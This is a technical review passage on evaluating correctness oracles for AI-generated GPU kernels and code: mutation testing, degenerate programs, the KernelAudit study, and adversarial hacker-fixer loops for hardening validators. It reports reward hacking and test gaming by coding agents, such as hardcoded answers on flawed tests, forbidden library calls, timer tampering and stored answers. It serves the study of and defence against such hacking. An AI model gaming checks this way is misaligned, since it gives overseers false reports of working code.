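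## Measuring how good an oracle is

A tester can check an oracle by running it on programs already known to be right or wrong. The tester needs the rates of both false accepts and false rejects, because an oracle that gives every program the same verdict will still have a rate of zero for one of them.

Testing an oracle on a handful of programs gives only weak evidence of its error rates. If it passes all n correct programs in a random sample, its false-reject rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 15% for 20 programs and 1% for 300. The same limit applies to the false-accept rate if the oracle rejects all n wrong programs in a sample, but only if those programs resemble the ones an agent will submit, which is hard to arrange.

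### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, the method FASER used to choose assertion bounds, dates from 1978 and scores a test by the share of mutants it rejects. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, applied the method to KernelBench's correctness check:

1. They started from a correct CUDA program for each of 188 problems.
2. They applied 124 fixed rules, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a bounds check, and got 10,303 mutants.
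3. They discarded mutants that did not compile or that compiled to the same code as another program, which left 8,253.
4. For each of these, they searched for an input that exposed the fault and on which the correct program still passed. They found one for 7,384 mutants.
5. They counted how many of the 7,384 KernelBench's own inputs caught.

KernelBench missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%. The rate varied greatly with the kind of fault:

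| Kind of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | A plus becomes a minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Two axes change places |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | Ties go to the wrong item |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | The last, partly filled block is skipped |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for each other |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | A running total is kept in fp16 |

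Nearly half of the mutants are arithmetic. If each kind of mutant had equal weight, the miss rate would be 28%. Some of the 869 mutants without an exposing input are probably equivalent to the original, so no test should reject them. If all 869 were real faults, the miss rate would be 26%.

A tester can use such a score to measure how much a repair helps. The stricter validator that Zhang and colleagues built catches 8.5 percentage points more mutants than KernelBench, with 4 points coming from its new inputs and 4.5 from its tighter tolerance. Du and colleagues did better with only two inputs per problem, which they chose using the mutants. Those inputs caught 98.0% of all the mutants and 94.8% of the mutants not used to choose them.

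Du and colleagues rebuilt Sarkar's fuzzer from its published description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times because its largest inputs made ordinary rounding errors exceed the tolerance. The reconstruction may be partly at fault, since Sarkar had released no code. The same team had earlier guessed wrong about the settings of Zhang and colleagues' validator and blamed the validator for the resulting false rejects.

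Other testers mutate the output instead of the program. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes changing one number in a correct answer by between 0.5 and 10 times the tolerance, because conspicuous errors can make a verifier look more reliable than it is. This test checks whether the verifier applies its tolerance correctly, but not whether the tolerance suits the task. For example, KernelBench's softmax check would do well on such a test even though it would accept an array of zeros.

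### A test that rejects 99% of mutants and accepts a constant

Small edits to correct code do not stand in for degenerate programs. Suppose a sampler should return normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes each one as μ + σ × z, where z is a standard normal draw. The test sets μ to 3 and σ to 2, takes 1,000 draws, and requires their average to be within 0.2 of 3. Changing one of the two arithmetic operators gives six mutants:

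| Mutant | Its draws | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| μ − σ × z | Correct, because z is symmetric around 0 | 0.2% |
| μ × σ × z | Mean 0 | almost 100% |
| μ / σ × z | Mean 0 | almost 100% |
| μ + σ + z | Mean 5 | almost 100% |
| μ + σ − z | Mean 5 | almost 100% |
| μ + σ / z | So erratic that their average is rarely near 3 | about 95% |

The first mutant is equivalent to the original. The test rejects the other five 99% of the time on average, which is an excellent mutation score, but a program that returns 3 on every call always passes.

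A mutation rule that deletes the term σ × z would have produced that program, but for most operations no small edit turns correct code into a constant or a table of stored answers. Unlike a degenerate program, a mutant usually still computes most of what the original does, and its error tends to show on ordinary inputs.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) offers some support from formal verification. It describes applying ten kinds of mutation to code that a proof tool had verified as correct. The tool rejected every mutant with changed arithmetic but only 65% of those with a replaced return value, the edit that most resembles a degenerate program. Some of the mutants it accepted were harmless because the specification allowed their behavior.

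A mutation score also averages over faults, but an agent needs only one fault that the oracle misses. If 2% of mutants survive, an agent searching thousands of programs may well find one with a similar fault. Standard mutants are even less useful for Bayesian models, because most of the mutants crashed when Jarma and colleagues tried them.

### Five degenerate programs

Degenerate programs appeared long before language models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) traces what may be the first recorded case in programming to GenProg, an evolutionary code-repair system. Its task was to sort a list, but it returned an empty one because the verifier checked only that the output was in order.

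A tester could run a fixed set of such programs against every new oracle. The set below combines the cases and constructed examples from earlier sections, and no published study appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Program | An oracle that accepts it | A check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns zeros | KernelBench's tolerance, on softmax | Error relative to the size of the correct output |
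| Returns a plausible constant | Row sums, for a softmax that writes 1/n everywhere | The ratio of two outputs in a row |
| Returns its input | KernelBench's ReLU test | Negative inputs at the original shape |
| Returns stored answers | Any test that reuses its inputs or runs a sampler only once | New inputs, or a comparison of two runs |
| Ignores the data | Simulation-based calibration of the parameters alone | Simulation-based calibration of the likelihood |

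When one of these programs passes, either the oracle is too weak or the task is too easy, as with the three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero.

The set is a minimum and does not include programs that do only part of the computation, such as the softmax kernel that handled each chunk of a row separately, or the hinge-loss kernel that was among the 453 left after Zhang and colleagues' tests. Mutants represent these partial faults better, so the two methods complement each other.

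### An audit of six validators

Mutants and degenerate programs come with known answers, but real submissions do not. Li and colleagues therefore built an audit, KernelAudit, to judge 716 kernels from seven collections, one of which consisted of 60 kernels constructed to call a library. Their two main collections came from CUDA-L1, a system trained by reinforcement learning, and Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. The audit judges each kernel on three dimensions:

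- **Outputs.** It runs 16 tests, with tolerances based on the reference's own rounding error.
- **Library use.** It replaces the result of a library call with random noise and checks whether the kernel's final output changes. If it does, the kernel depends on that call, and it fails if the task forbids the call. The audit also compares the GPU programs that run with a list of 23,666 known library routines.
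- **Timing.** It checks whether the reported time covers all the work.

The audit passed 172 kernels, failed 397 and left 147 (20.5%) undecided. The table compares the audit's verdicts with those of six existing validators, leaving out the undecided kernels. Li and colleagues had to reconstruct the last two validators from published descriptions.

| Validator | Share of accepted kernels that fail the audit | Share of kernels failing the audit that it accepts | Share of kernels passing the audit that it rejects |
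|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 65.8% | 75.1% | 9.9% |
| KernelGYM | 66.9% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| robust-kbench | 63.7% | 66.8% | 12.2% |
| CUDA-Agent | 56.4% | 51.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepReinforce | 62.6% | 67.8% | 6.4% |
| MusaCoder | 51.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% |

The first column depends on how many bad kernels are in the pool, so only the other two describe the validator. KernelGYM has a loose tolerance and, as tested, no check on library use. It rejects the fewest good kernels and accepts the most bad ones. The robust-kbench validator has the tightest tolerance, 10⁻⁵, and rejects the most good kernels.

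Among the accepted kernels from the two main collections, 51.9–67.5% relied on a forbidden library, while 4.0–10.1% gave wrong outputs, depending on the validator. Only the wrong-output figure measures the oracle, because comparing outputs cannot reveal a library call. That figure is in the same range as the 3.2% of accepted kernels that Biberstein and colleagues found to be wrong by analysing code.

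The library figure also depends on Li and colleagues' own ban on library calls for the core computation, which the prompts behind the two main collections did not include. KernelBench had accepted 117 of the CUDA-L1 kernels that the audit could assess, and all 117 failed the audit.

### What human reviewers made of the audit

Two reviewers examined 120 of the kernels without seeing any verdicts, and a third person settled the 29 cases where they disagreed. With the sample weighted to represent the whole pool, the audit failed 96% of the kernels the reviewers judged defective but passed only 63% of those they judged clean (a specificity of 0.626). On the main collections, an estimated 44.2–51.6% of accepted kernels had a defect based on the reviewers' judgements, compared with 56.1–70.8% based on the audit.

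Some of the gap comes from disagreement about the rules. The reviewers allowed library calls that were declared in a kernel's description. They passed one handwritten kernel that spent 99.6% of its GPU time in NVIDIA's library, because its description stated that the matrix products were unchanged, but the audit failed it. Even the two reviewers agreed with each other on library use only 80% of the time, so a clearer contract would probably improve these figures more than a better test would.

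The undecided kernels add further uncertainty. A check most often went unresolved because the reference's own rounding error exceeded the audit's ceiling. Of 19 undecided kernels in the human sample, the reviewers judged eight defective and eight clean, and could not classify the other three. The main-collection false-accept figures would fall to 49.2–60.3% if every undecided kernel that a validator accepted were clean, and rise to 61.5–75.3% if every one were defective.

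Li and colleagues also tested the audit on 12 kernels with planted faults and four correct ones. Its output tests passed all four correct kernels and caught ten of the faulty ones. They missed a kernel that returned an old saved result and one that worked only for a particular shape. These faults resemble the stored answers and the shape-specific ReLU kernel. The audit still rejected both kernels because they used a library, but it would probably have passed a kernel with either fault and no library call.

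One of its tests calls the kernel three times in a row, which exposed a fault that the single-call tests missed. A kernel computing the exponential of a square root was right on the first call and badly wrong on the next two.

The audit found no timing violations, but it may have missed some. It caught two planted kernels that tampered with the timer but missed a third that kept some of its work from being timed.

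Stricter checking also leaves users with fewer kernels. For each of 232 tasks, Li and colleagues used each validator to choose one kernel from five candidates. The six validators yielded a kernel for 40–91% of tasks, and human reviewers judged 15–41% of those kernels unsafe. The audit yielded a kernel for only 27% of tasks, with one or two unsafe kernels out of 62. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on what happens to the tasks left without a kernel. A library can keep its existing kernel, but a training run that rejects most honest work may teach the model something other than honest work.

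### When tests refuse valid answers

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and let them see most of the tests. Nine problems had flawed tests, which either accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Agent | Hardcoded answers on 145 sound problems | Hardcoded answers on 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
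| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

On some of the flawed problems, the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an agent could hardly pass without copying it. Nine problems is a small sample, and 44.4% is four of them, but the difference appears for all three agents.

One test had a flaw typical of numerical code. It required a different number of decimal places for each answer, with no stated rule. An agent computed the right values and then hardcoded the format for each known case. Gabor and colleagues did not count this as hacking, although hardcoding known cases is also a hacking technique, and the agent had no honest way to pass the test.

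False rejects during training also strengthen hacks directly. Suppose GRPO makes 16 attempts at a task, of which eight are honest and correct, one is hardcoded and passes, and seven fail. If the oracle accepts the honest solutions, nine attempts pass, and the earlier formula gives each an advantage of √(7/9), or 0.88. If the oracle wrongly rejects them, only the hardcoded attempt passes. Its advantage rises to √15, or 3.9, and training pushes the model away from the honest solutions.

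Models do not always hack when honest work cannot pass. On *ImpossibleBench*, another benchmark, which changes tests so that they are wrong, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of contest problems and Sonnet 4 on about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer than a false one. If so, models may be more likely to hack an oracle that is slightly too strict than one that is obviously broken.

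### Hardening a validator by attacking it

Closing the holes in a validator can easily make it too strict. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the repairs with three roles:

1. A hacker agent tries up to three times to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. If an attack works, a fixer agent changes the validator to reject it.
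3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the changed validator rejects the solution, the loop discards the change and the fixer tries again.

The loop stops when the hacker runs out of attacks or after ten rounds. Zhong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Terminal Bench, the second benchmark in the table, consists of command-line tasks.

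| | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Published attacks that succeed | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| New attacks that succeed | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest solutions that pass | 98% → 0% | 76% → 65% |

The hardened KernelBench validator rejected every honest kernel. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference solution as the solver. The reference never loads custom GPU code in the standard way, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that loading method along with the attacks. A further repair relaxed two of the new checks, which restored the pass rate for honest kernels to 98% while still blocking the attacks.

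The new defences on KernelBench do the following:

- They run the reference and the candidate in separate processes.
- They keep the candidate from replacing functions the validator relies on, or from inspecting the validator while it runs.
- They require the output to be an ordinary array that the candidate has finished computing.
- They make the timer wait for all GPU work.
- They draw seeds that the candidate cannot predict.

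Only the last of these strengthens the test of whether the numbers are right. The 0% also reflects how Zhong and colleagues tested the validator. They used one task, multiplying square matrices, and counted an attack only if it reported a speedup of at least 12. The chunked softmax kernel that fooled Agarwal and colleagues scored 1.741, so it would not have counted. The result is therefore good evidence about tampering but provides little evidence about tolerances.

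In an October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) paid more attention to honest solutions. Each change to the validator had to pass a review, and the changed validator had to accept a stored collection of legitimate solutions and a new one written from scratch. On Terminal Bench, 91.2% of honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed after hardening, compared with 93.1% before. Without these safeguards, 71.2% passed after hardening.

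On 53 KernelBench tasks, honest pass rates stayed within two percentage points of their starting values, and attacks by models that could not see the hardened validator almost never worked. But models that could read its source code still succeeded in 44–81% of attempts, so the validator's protection depends partly on secrecy.

### Known-good controls

The solver in these loops is a known-good control, a correct program that the validator must accept. The reference solution on KernelBench showed that one control is not enough. Zeng and colleagues describe a validator that, after a change, accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new one because it needed a file that the validator no longer copied. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a simpler routine, in which the benchmark's builders attacked their own verifiers and tested each new check against both the attack and the reference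 solutions.

For numerical code, the controls should differ in ways the contract allows, such as adding numbers in another order or using a different algorithm. For a sampler, at least one control should use its random numbers differently from the reference. An oracle that rejects any of these controls is testing for resemblance to the reference as well as correctness.

A control also tests the setup around the oracle. Agarwal and colleagues' control, a handwritten kernel, exposed four of their ten measurement errors, each of which had led them to a confident but wrong conclusion. One setting would have made almost every kernel written in Triton appear to fail to compile, when the test program could not run Triton at all. Two of the ten errors hid good results, and fixing both revealed three genuine convolution speedups.
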